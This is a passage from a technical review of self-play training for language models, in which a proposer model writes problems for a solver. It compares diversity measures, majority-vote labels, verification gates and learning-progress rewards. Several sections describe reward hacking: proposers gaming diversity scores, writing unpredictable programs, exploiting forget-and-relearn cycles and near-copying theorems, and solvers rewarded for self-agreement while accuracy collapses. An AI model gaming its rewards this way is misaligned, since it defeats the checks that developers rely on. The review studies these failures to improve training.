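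If a repeated template depends on ten particular tokens and each has a 75% chance of remaining, all ten are available in only about 6% of batches (0.75¹⁰), so the proposer can't rely on one fixed wording. In the final round, proposers trained with 25% of tokens removed used 36% more distinct tokens than the baseline for the 4B model and 52% more for the 8B model.

The solver's results, averaged over six mathematics tests and three runs, depended on the model's size:

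| Tokens removed | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The 4.4-point gain at 8B is substantial but uncertain, because about 1.8 points of it came from one test, AMC, on which the baseline's score had a standard error of 7.7 points. The method lowered scores when an 8B proposer wrote questions for a 4B solver, and it did not consistently help a small model already trained to follow instructions.

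A separate experiment gives better evidence about the questions themselves. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from several 8B runs, kept only those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on questions written with vocabulary dropout averaged 41.3, and the one trained on the baseline's questions averaged 38.2. This difference can't come from wrong answers in one set or from the interaction between a particular proposer and solver. Two other methods limit the proposer's updates to slow its loss of entropy. They barely changed the length or variety of its questions, and the models trained on those questions averaged 39.4 and 37.5.

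### Could the measures of variety be gamed?

Any score for variety that enters the reward gives the proposer another target. The first weakness in this table is an observed one, and the others follow from how the measures work:

| Method | What counts as different | A possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | New wording within the batch | Reword the same problem |
| R-Diverse | A new solution program | Add a pointless final step, such as dividing the answer by 7 and giving the remainder |
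| Prism | A rarely visited topic cluster | Dress the same problem in the vocabulary of a neglected topic |
| *OCNR* | Distance from past questions in the solver's representation | Write strange or garbled text |
| Vocabulary dropout | No new score beyond R-Zero's; some words are unavailable | Use synonyms |

R-Diverse's translation step adds another risk. The coding model is instructed to guess the intended logic of a flawed question rather than report the flaw, so even a broken question gets a program and can count as new. Prism's coverage figures also deserve less weight because, as the paper acknowledges, Mishra measured coverage with the same embedding model and clusters that the reward uses. The increase from 65 to 107 clusters shows that the proposer learned to earn the bonus, but confirming that the mathematics became more varied would require a different measure.

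Vocabulary dropout has an advantage here because it adds no new measure of variety to the proposer's reward. The reward still includes R-Zero's penalty for similar wording, but it doesn't include measures of meaning or learnable structure, so Dineen and colleagues could use those as independent checks. With 25% of tokens removed, overlap in wording roughly halved, and a score for the effective number of question types rose by about 15. *Epiplexity*, an estimate of how much learnable structure the questions contain, was about 35% higher. In the baseline, the measures of meaning and learnable structure stopped improving during training while overlap in wording hardly changed, so tracking wording alone would have missed the problem.

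### Statistics that reveal a collapse

The rewards are also a poor warning of repetition. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked nine rounds of self-play on the three kinds of task from *Absolute Zero*. The rewards gradually rose, but epiplexity, a measure of learnable information, was unstable and did not rise with them.

A student project gives a small illustration of what to monitor. For a Stanford course in 2026, Allen and Stäblein, in *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, trained a proposer and a solver, each with 0.5B parameters, on Countdown. In this puzzle, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, for example (26 − 4) × 2 = 44. The students produced two opposite failures:

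| Statistic | Too easy | Too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's training | Large updates, weakly tied to the starting model | Small updates, strongly tied to the starting model |
| Solve rate on proposed problems | Close to 1 | 0.17 when there were solvable problems; the target was 0.4 |
| Proposer's reward | Fell to 0 | 0 on 71% of steps |
| Solvable problems reaching the solver | Not the cause of the failure | None on 71% of steps |

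The proposer's reward falls to zero in both cases, so the solve rate is needed to tell which failure occurred. The last row exposed a programming error. The code needed problems in multiples of eight and rounded down, so a step with seven solvable problems used none of them. Without that statistic, the zero rewards would have looked like the result of problems that were too hard.

After the students fixed the error, the solve rate rose to around the target, but the best solver got 45.5% of its attempts right, compared with 54.7% for ordinary training on a fixed set of puzzles. With one run per setting and 50 test puzzles, these results are weak evidence about larger systems. Allen and Stäblein's statistics also can't detect repetition, because they would all look normal if a proposer kept setting the same solvable puzzle at the right difficulty.

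### Equal terms and longer runs

The published scores for these methods can't be compared directly. Before any self-play, the same 4B Qwen3 model scored 87.8% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, in the R-Diverse paper, 72.6% in Mishra's paper and 63.5% in Dineen and colleagues' paper. These differences are far larger than the gains the papers attribute to variety. The training also differs. Dineen and colleagues' solver learns from the proposer's stated answer instead of the solver's most common answer.

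Mishra reports running a new implementation of R-Zero under the same conditions as Prism, but on five of the seven tests the R-Zero scores match those in Li and colleagues' table to two decimal places. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so it is safer to treat Prism's advantage as measured against published figures.

The closest thing to a fair test is in *Questioning the Questions*, whose researchers ran several methods in one framework for five rounds. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests, taken from each method's best round:

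| Method | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| *OCNR* | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |

R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero on the 4B model shrinks from 3.5 points in its own paper to 0.7 here. But taking the best round hides any later decline, and preventing that decline was R-Diverse's main achievement. R-Quest, the researchers' own method, had an advantage over the others because its solver first trained on about 1,900 questions that a much stronger model had labelled as valid or invalid. The comparison leaves out Prism and vocabulary dropout.

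To test variety, R-Quest uses a fixed copy of the starting model to compare each question with eight others from the same batch. If the model classifies any of the eight as the same type, the question loses its difficulty reward. A question whose type makes up a fraction p of the batch has a chance of about (1 − p)⁸ of passing, which is 43% at p = 0.1 and 6% at p = 0.3. By the fifth round, the five largest types made up 24% of the solver's training questions, compared with 69% under R-Zero.

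Comparing each question with sixteen others increased variety, cutting the share of the five most common question types in round four from 30% to 17%, but the solver did worse in every round. The researchers suggest that the stricter check also rejected harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver could still have learned from.

In ten-round runs with the 4B model, R-Zero's accuracy peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 in the tenth, far below the starting model's. The full R-Quest system, which checks questions for variety and rejects invalid ones, reached its highest score, 51.9, in the tenth round. With only the variety check, accuracy peaked above R-Zero's best but collapsed in the later rounds. With only the validity check, it declined slightly but stayed above the starting model's.

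In this test, variety alone did not sustain improvement, and removing broken questions mattered more. But R-Quest checks for variety only within a batch, which is one of the two gaps that R-Diverse was designed to close. The ten-round test in *Questioning the Questions* doesn't include R-Diverse or *OCNR*, so it remains unknown whether a memory of earlier rounds would have prevented the late collapse.

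## Checking the problems and their answers

In the ten-round R-Quest runs, rejecting invalid questions protected the solver better than checking for variety did. Some invalid questions have no definite answer, and even a valid question can enter training with a wrong answer. In both cases, the solver's reward no longer depends on whether its answer is correct.

The answer to a self-made problem can come from several places:

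| Source | Where the answer comes from | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code executor | A run of the proposer's program | The program may give a different output next time |
| Proof checker | No stored answer; the checker tests each solution against a formal requirement | The requirement may be too weak or pointless |
| Hidden document | A text that the proposer reads and the solver doesn't | The proposer may misread the text |
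| Majority vote | The solver's own most common answer | The solver may usually be wrong |

*Absolute Zero* relies on an executor, and R-Zero relies on a vote.

### Why a vote can reward a wrong answer

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts to count the primes between 100 and 150. The correct count is 10, but the solver's most common answer is 9:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward from a verifier | Reward from a vote | Reward for agreement |
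|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

When the vote decides which answer is rewarded, GRPO gives each 9 an advantage of +1 and each 10 an advantage of −1, so training makes the correct answer, 10, less likely. R-Zero's proposer would also earn its full reward for this question, because exactly half the answers match the voted answer.

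The last column shows a related scheme, in which each attempt earns the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If the solver makes n attempts and gives its possible answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, its average reward is:

1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × (q₁² + q₂² + …)

The reward in this formula does not depend on which answer is correct. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the solver always gives the same answer. The solver already does this on easy problems. On an ambiguous problem, such as "name a number between 1 and 10", it can learn to say 7 every time, since nothing in the problem favours another answer.

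*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more likely, which increases its share of the next vote. It also finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows where this loop led for a 1.5B model on AIME25, a set of contest problems. The majority vote was almost never right, and during training the share of attempts giving the most common answer rose toward 1 while accuracy fell to 0. Both papers use existing problems, so this can happen without a proposer.

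### How R-Zero's labels decayed

In R-Zero, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63% over three iterations, according to figures *Beyond Uncertainty* cites from Huang and colleagues. The questions were getting harder, so the fall doesn't mean the solver got worse at any particular question.

R-Zero's design makes some decline in the accuracy of its answers hard to avoid. A vote is usually most reliable when nearly all the answers agree, but the proposer's reward discourages questions that produce this agreement, and the filter discards them.

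Keeping only the questions on which the solver's attempts largely agree would not remove every wrong label either. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about video, gets its answers by running code, so they can be compared with the labels that a vote among the solver's attempts would have given. Over 7,420 groups of eight attempts, the vote would have been wrong in 52.5%. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight attempts chose the same wrong option. The solver was weak at these questions, so votes may do better elsewhere.

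Building a label from answers to smaller parts of the problem improves accuracy, but accuracy can still fall from round to round. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), 90.6% of such labels for tasks in Bash, a command language, were correct in the first round and 80.6% in the third. For labels produced directly, accuracy fell from 7.9% to 0.5%.

Pseudo-labels do not always become less accurate as training continues. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that they became more accurate with each iteration on a collection of unlabelled problems. Its method keeps the 70% of pseudo-labelled problems on which the model is least uncertain, and it has no proposer rewarded for making the model uncertain.

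### Seven combinations of gate and reward

Pu and colleagues tested whether a system can still work with a poor reward if it admits only sound problems. They separately varied the data gate and the source of the answers behind each role's reward in the output-prediction loop. All runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and lasted up to 700 steps.

With the gate off, every proposal the system could parse entered the pool. A *grounded* solver earned 1 for matching the executor's output. A *self-consistency* solver earned the share of its sixteen attempts that agreed, as in the last column of the prime-counting example. The proposer always earned 1 − s, and the researchers measured s against either the executor's output or the output the proposer claimed.

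They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language that the model had never seen in its earlier training. The language has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), NEG(x)) gives 3 when x is 2 and y is 1.

| Proposer measures s against | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
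|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Executor | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Executor | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Executor | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | About 0.14 | About 0.53 |

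In Python, every run that used the gate learned, while every run without it ended far below the starting model. The same split appeared on tests of predicting a program's input and of writing code. In the artificial language, the gains from training with the gate are less certain. Each score comes from 150 test items, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.58 without the gate is practically the same as 0.60 with it. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be sampling error.

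The self-consistency solver did well with the gate even though its reward never used the correct answer. When a program is clear, many attempts can reach the right output by following the code, while mistakes tend to differ, so the most common answer is probably the correct one. Without the gate, the solver's reward for agreement approached the maximum of 1 within about 200 steps while its accuracy approached 0.

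### Why a correct reward failed in Python

The grounded solver failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on the random seed Python uses for hashing. For example, a program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order each time Python starts. The solver may predict one valid order when the executor has recorded another, so its reward depends partly on luck. Once programs like this filled the pool, the solver had little left to learn from.

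The proposer's reward probably made the problem worse, because 1 − s is highest for a program whose output nobody can predict. The artificial language doesn't allow such programs, so its interpreter excludes them as the gate would, and the grounded solvers stayed near their starting level.

The gate runs each program twice, which can miss programs with random output. A program that prints "heads" or "tails" at random gives the same output twice half the time. With ten runs, it would pass only once in 512 tries.

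### When the proposer has better information

Without the gate, the self-consistency solver collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer measured s against the executor than when it measured s against its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that the better-informed proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver can most easily settle on a shared answer.

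This explanation is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The reward formula suggests an alternative explanation, which they did not test. A proposer that knows the true output earns the most for programs the solver gets wrong, so the solver then practises agreeing with itself on those programs. A proposer that relies on its own claims about the output sometimes gets a high reward when the solver is right and the claim is wrong, so it is less accurate at selecting programs the solver gets wrong.

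The effect is uncertain. In Python, both runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they collapsed. In the artificial language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18. The paper gives one result for each combination, so the differences between runs could be partly chance.

### Letting bad tasks through

The researchers also opened the gate gradually. Let ε be the probability that it admits a task that fails its check, so that ε = 0 is the strict gate and ε = 1 is no gate. They used the self-consistency solver, a proposer that relied on its own claims, and seven values of ε:

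| ε | What happened late in training |
|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy on output prediction was 0.674; the solver's reward exceeded its training accuracy by 0.16 |
| 0.05 | Accuracy was 0.668, but the gap between reward and training accuracy grew to 0.44 |
| 0.20 | Accuracy was 0.651 |
| 0.40 | Accuracy was 0.004, though a mixed set of tests still scored slightly above its starting level |
| 0.70 | The mixed score also fell below its starting level |

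The gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy therefore gave an early warning, while the mixed score hid the collapse at ε = 0.40. Measuring the gap requires an independent source of correct answers, which a system without a verifier lacks.

For comparison, Pu and colleagues cite work on fixed sets of problems in which training still achieved most of the normal gain when the verifier was wrong up to 15% of the time. They suggest that self-play is more fragile because bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next. But ε isn't the share of bad tasks in the pool, so the two percentages measure different things.

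Late in training, the strict gate admitted fewer than 1% of proposals to the pool, and the fully grounded run stopped improving after it had exhausted its old problems. The researchers tried opening the gate slightly, to ε = 0.05, after 150 strict steps. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the run that stayed strict. But a 5% leak from the beginning had barely affected accuracy. It would be odd if the same leak did more harm by starting later, so the gap probably reflects large differences between individual runs.

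### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the data gate, not the design of the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. Their Python results are strong evidence that a good source of answers can't make training work on programs without a stable output. But they varied only the source of the answers and kept the proposer's formula at 1 − s in every run, so the experiment doesn't show how the *Absolute Zero* rule, which gives no reward for impossible tasks, would perform without a gate. That rule would still reward a proposer for random programs whose output the solver sometimes guesses correctly, so a gate would probably remain necessary.

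The gate removes only invalid tasks. It would admit a program that adds 2 and 3, or the same useful program a thousand times. It would not have stopped Bailey and colleagues' proposer from writing long "or" statements, because those were valid theorems. A gate can keep the solver's answers meaningful, but the proposer's reward and instructions still determine whether the problems are worth solving.

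### A proof checker for programs

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a proof checker, Verus, instead of an executor. The proposer writes a formal specification, which states what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a Rust program and any proof steps needed. Verus accepts the program only if it meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas unit tests check only the inputs they include.

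One round goes as follows:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification, and Verus checks them.
2. The researchers retrain the original 3B model on the accepted programs, using at most one per specification.
3. The proposer sees twelve specifications labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible, according to the solver's latest solve rate, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty.
4. A filter removes duplicates and malformed specifications, and the rest join the pool.

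The proposer gets new examples in its prompt but no reward, so it doesn't learn to exploit a reward. Verus sometimes rejects a correct program. GRPO would penalise the solver for that program, but here the solver trains only on accepted programs, so the rejected one goes unused.

The system started from 274 specifications. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on those specifications (Dafny2Verus) and on two other sets, with each score averaged over five runs:

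| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Trains on unchecked solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| No new specifications | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

When the new problems came without checked solutions, the model did about as well on MBPP as one that received no new specifications, and worse on the other two sets. On Dafny2Verus and MBPP, refreshing the examples mattered more than the difficulty labels. The labels gave only rough control over difficulty, since the solver's average solve rate was 55% on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

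When Wilf and colleagues removed the filter for malformed specifications, the solver's accuracy didn't fall. Verus never accepts a solution to a malformed specification, so no malformed task could enter training. The solver did need 2.1 times as much computation, because only 47.7% of the unique specifications were valid. As in the artificial language, a separate filter adds little protection when an invalid problem can't produce a reward.

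Verus can't check whether a valid specification is worth meeting. If a specification requires only that a list end up sorted, a program that empties the list satisfies it. The proposer has no reward that favours such specifications, but a trained proposer might learn to write them.

### Answers from a hidden document

In most subjects, answers can't be checked by running code or using a proof checker. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes answers from documents instead. A single model acts as the proposer, which reads a passage and writes a question and answer, and as the solver, which answers the question without seeing the passage. The answer key comes from the passage, so it doesn't depend on what the solver would answer.

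With v = s(1 − s), the proposer's reward for a correctly formatted question is:

r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

A question receives a reward of 1 when the solver succeeds in half its attempts, about 0.37 when it succeeds in one of eight, and 0.04 when it always fails. A badly formatted question receives −0.1.

SPICE trained on 20,000 documents. With it, a 4B Qwen3 model's average over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for *Absolute Zero*. SPICE also had the highest average with three other models, but some of those results need checking. With OctoThinker-8B, its score equals the best competing score to one decimal place on seven of the eleven tests, which would be very unlikely in independent runs.

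In a separate comparison, the model scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Documents supply new subjects as well as more reliable answers, so the gain could come from either or both. Scores also varied with the type of document and question. Mathematical documents alone gave averages of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while general documents gave 44.4 and 37.0. Multiple-choice questions alone gave 46.9 and 35.7, and open questions alone gave 52.5 and 31.8.

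Liu and colleagues also kept the documents and changed the proposer's reward. The last column averages all eleven tests, using the scores in the other two columns:

| Proposer's reward | Mathematics | General reasoning | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* rule | 48.2 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 1 for a mixture of successes and failures, otherwise 0 | 48.6 | 31.6 | 42.4 |
| R-Zero rule | 50.0 | 33.9 | 44.1 |
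| SPICE rule | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

The paper's overall figures for the first three rows are up to 1.2 points lower than the recalculated averages. On those averages, the choice of reward made a difference of 3.0 points, almost as much as the 3.2 points from adding documents. This is evidence that reward design matters even when the answers come from a reliable source, although the paper gives no margin of error. The two best reward rules both favour a solve rate of one half.

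SPICE checks a question's format but, unlike DARC, doesn't check whether the document supports the stated answer. As in DARC, the proposer can also ask for an obscure fact that the solver can only guess. With four options, such a question earns the proposer an average of about 0.68 over eight attempts, out of a highest possible average of about 0.91.

### Asking a second model

When there is no verifier or document, another model can sometimes expose a shared mistake. *Beyond Uncertainty* uses three versions of the solver when training R-Zero's proposer. Two are the same 4B model sampled with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a 3B Llama model. Each version attempts each problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as its choice. The proposer gets a bonus based on the entropy of the three choices, which is 0 if they all agree, 0.58 if one differs, and 1 if all three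 differ.

Suppose both copies of the 4B model always answer A and the Llama model always answers B. R-Zero's measure would rate the question as trivial if it used only the 4B model. The bonus shows that another model disagrees, but not which answer is right. The solver still trains on majority-vote labels, so a confident mistake can remain labeled as correct.

The method averaged 45.7 on three sets of competition problems, compared with 44.4 for R-Zero, but scored 0.6 points lower on school arithmetic. The R-Zero model had completed one iteration, while the new method added another round of proposer and solver training, so some of the small gain may come from the extra training. Because the experiment lasted only one such round, it also can't show whether disagreement between models prevents pseudo-labels from decaying in later rounds.

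### A judge that trains alongside the solver

Open-ended requests may have no single correct answer for models to agree on. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model as a judge. The solver earns the judge's score for its response, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's average score, less a penalty for repetition. The system trains the solver on the tasks where the scores of its responses vary most. This should exclude many impossible requests, because every response to them scores badly.

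A fixed judge may stop distinguishing good answers from better ones as the solver improves. J-Zero therefore trains the judge too, on pairs of responses whose order the researchers assume in advance:

- The solver's answer should be better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts should be better than the solver's direct answer.

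The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, to check these assumptions. It picked the solver's answer over the proposer's in 87.9% of comparisons at first and in about 66% later. It picked the assembled answer in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first iteration, so most of those pairs trained the judge on the wrong order. That share was above half from the fourth iteration on and later reached 70% to 80%.

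The 4B model's average scores were:

| Method | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero improved through all ten iterations, while the version with a fixed judge levelled off after about three. Training the judge clearly helped on the open-ended tests, but the fixed-judge version still achieved more than half of the gain there and most of it on the other tests. That judge was an existing 8B reward model, so the system didn't learn from scratch what makes a good answer.

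Chu and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with larger models, or with one model as proposer, solver and judge. It is also unclear how developers would notice a judge going wrong without a stronger model to check it. Rising rewards for the solver wouldn't be evidence that the judge was right, because the judge assigns them.

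## Paying for what the solver learns, and incentives that reach into later rounds

The proposer can be rewarded for how much a task improves the solver, measured by testing the solver before and after it trains on the task. This is more direct than predicting the improvement from solve rates, novelty scores or validity checks.

### Learning progress as a reward

Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) is an early form of this idea. It searches for a new task together with a change to the solver. The old solver must fail the task, and the changed solver must solve it along with every task accepted earlier. These conditions exclude both trivial and impossible tasks.

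Later methods replace these conditions with a measured quantity called learning progress:

r = P(after training) − P(before training)

Here P is the solver's performance on some test. A trivial or impossible task earns no reward, because practice on it doesn't change P. Guessing a coin toss also earns no reward on average, though R-Zero's rule would reward it. A repeated problem earns less each time as the solver masters it.

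If P covers only the proposed task, memorising an arbitrary fact counts as progress. If P covers a fixed set of real problems, the proposer has to write tasks that help the solver with those problems, but someone has to supply the problems.

Measurements of progress are also noisy. Suppose a round of training raises a solver's true accuracy from 50% to 51%. If researchers test it on 64 random questions before the round and 64 others after it, the measured difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Reducing that error to one point would take about 5,000 questions each time. Using the same questions in both tests helps, but the gain from a single round may still be too small to detect. Measuring progress also takes more compute than estimating a solve rate, because it requires a training run and a test rather than a few attempts at a task.

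A proposer can also gain reward by letting the solver forget a topic and then relearn it. If P covers only the current round's topic, a proposer that alternates between divisibility and geometry isn't penalized when the divisibility score falls during the geometry round. When practice then raises that score from 0.6 back to 0.9, the proposer receives a reward of 0.3, and it can repeat the cycle. PowerPlay prevents this by requiring the solver to keep solving every earlier task, though the list to check keeps growing. Alternatively, a fixed test that covers both topics would reduce the proposer's reward when the divisibility score falls.

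### SOAR: progress on problems the student could not solve

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) used learning progress to help a language model with problems it couldn't solve. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 128 attempts at each problem in MATH and HARP, two collections of competition problems, and kept the ones it never solved. They used half of these for training and half for the final test.

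In their system, SOAR, the proposer (the teacher) and the solver (the student) start as copies of that model. One round goes as follows:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the hard problems, and no verifier checks its answers.
2. Copies of the student train on each set for ten short steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 problems from the hard training half, and the system compares its accuracy with that of the student before training.
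4. The teacher receives the average gain for a set as the reward for every question in it, and the system discards the trained copies.

For a set X, the reward is:

R(X) = accuracy of the student trained on X − accuracy of the current student

If the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the best trained copy becomes the new starting student. The researchers call this a promotion. The threshold is low, since solving one extra problem out of 64 is a gain of about 0.016. Runs lasted up to 200 rounds and had at most four promotions.

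They then trained fresh students on the hard problems together with the questions that had led to promotions. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts solved a hard MATH test problem:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6% |
| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts per problem | 12.4% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's questions | 18.9% |

On HARP, SOAR's questions added 4.2 percentage points. The official MATH training set of 6,750 easier problems helped more, but SOAR's questions produced three quarters of that set's gain on the hard MATH problems.

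To test the reward itself, Sundaram and colleagues trained other teachers in the same way but rewarded them for questions of moderate difficulty. On both MATH and HARP, students learned less on average from these teachers' questions than from SOAR's. One of the three teachers wrote questions that produced little or no progress, though others were highly effective. Questions from the teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty were also much less varied. By one measure, 128 of their questions contained effectively 10.8 distinct ideas, compared with 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR's MATH and HARP teachers and 34.9 for an untrained teacher.

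Three solve-rate teachers are too few to estimate how often such training fails. On OlympiadBench, a third collection that SOAR hadn't trained on, the questions from SOAR's MATH run only matched those from the solve-rate teachers. Some students also did well on an untrained teacher's questions. SOAR mainly made good results more reliable.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged that 63% of the promotion questions were well posed but only 32.8% had a fully correct answer, compared with 55% of the solve-rate teachers' questions. In R-Quest's ten-round runs, by contrast, rejecting invalid questions was the more important protection. One likely reason is that SOAR's students train on only a few hundred of these questions, along with real problems that have correct answers, so errors have less time to accumulate.

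### CPMöbius: a coach rewarded for the player's progress

*CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a single solver keep learning instead of resetting it after each trial. The paper calls the proposer the coach and the solver the player. In each round, the coach writes 16 questions and the player answers each one 16 times. As in R-Zero, a majority vote supplies the pseudo-labels, and a filter keeps only questions on which 20% to 80% of the answers agree. The player trains on these questions and then takes a fixed test of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

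If s is the share of answers that agree with the pseudo-label, the coach earns this for each question:

r = s × (test accuracy after the round − test accuracy before it)

The change in accuracy is the same for all 16 questions, so their rewards within a round differ only because of s. If accuracy rises by 0.02, the coach earns 0.015 for a question with s = 0.75 and 0.005 for one with s = 0.25. When accuracy rises, the coach therefore earns the most for the easiest questions that the filter allows, and without the filter it would earn the most for trivial ones.

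The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. R-Zero's training took 60 steps in total, so the last column shows CPMöbius after 60 steps:

| Player | Before | R-Zero | CPMöbius | CPMöbius, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.3 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 26.9 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 21.3 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 36.9 | 40.7 | 37.1 |

After the same number of steps, CPMöbius was clearly ahead only on OctoThinker. The steps differ in size, so this isn't a comparison at equal compute. In the full runs, much of its lead came from one test, Minerva. Without it, the lead on the 1.5B model shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.3.

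The coach was also a 7B model that had already trained on 4,000 existing examples, whereas R-Zero's proposer starts as a copy of its solver. When the coach skipped this initial training, the 1.5B player reached only 23.7, barely above its starting score. When the coach was frozen after its initial training, the player reached 25.3, so training the coach during the loop added 3.5 points in that experiment.

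It is less certain that the progress reward caused this gain. Li and colleagues repeated the training with Minerva or OlympiadBench as the coach's test. The players' average scores rose each time, but in two of the four runs the player finished with a lower score on the test that determined the coach's reward. The 7B player fell from 34.6 to 33.5 on Minerva, and the 1.5B player from 23.4 to 21.4 on OlympiadBench. If the final evaluations match the ones used during training, the total measured progress in those runs was negative. The players may have improved mainly through majority-vote training on suitable questions.

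### CompassPlay: the direction in which a task moves the solver

SOAR needs many training runs and gives 64 questions the same score. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates each task's benefit without training on it. It scores a task by the direction of the update, while PACE scored a level by how far an update would move the solver.

The solver's loss on a problem is a number that falls as the solver assigns more probability to the correct solution. Its gradient lists how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. Let g be the gradient on a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref the average gradient on some reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task then has this effect:

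reduction in the reference loss ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

The dot product, g · g_ref, multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. A task can get a large product just because its gradient is large, so the reward divides by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

Suppose a solver has two parameters and g_ref is (1, 0). Tasks with gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) both get a reward of 0.6, although the second gradient's dot product with g_ref is ten times as large. A task with gradient (0, 2) gets 0 because training on it doesn't affect the reference loss, and one with gradient (−1, 0) gets −1 because training on it makes that loss worse. The proposer receives this reward only for tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

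The first experiment used the *Absolute Zero* loop with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reference was 32 problems from the MATH training set, which the proposer never saw:

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| *Absolute Zero* rule | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

The last two rows average three runs each, and the row with no proposer reward comes from one run. The gain of 1.5 points over the *Absolute Zero* rule in coding is about 3.5 times its standard error, but the gain of 2.7 in mathematics is only 1.5 times. Calculating the gradients also takes time, and at about 69 GPU-hours the leads were only 1.0 and 0.7 points. CompassPlay's reward also used 32 solved mathematics problems that the other proposers' rewards didn't, so part of the mathematics gain may come from them.

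The same paper compares the method with its own version of SOAR, which finished at 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in mathematics after 109 GPU-hours, below the untrained model. Each round took 16 short training runs and produced only two to four different rewards for 256 problems. This shows why measuring progress takes so much compute, but it isn't a fair test of SOAR's quality, because this version was run once for 20 rounds, compared with up to 200 in the original, and the researchers list five departures from the original method, including training on one problem type at each inner step.

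In a second experiment, with theorems in Lean, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a related one. The reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the theorem in the prompt, so the proposer could get almost perfect alignment by copying that theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. In an earlier check, 77.5% were the original theorem with only the names changed. Under an ordinary solve-rate reward, fewer than 1% were near-copies by round 40.

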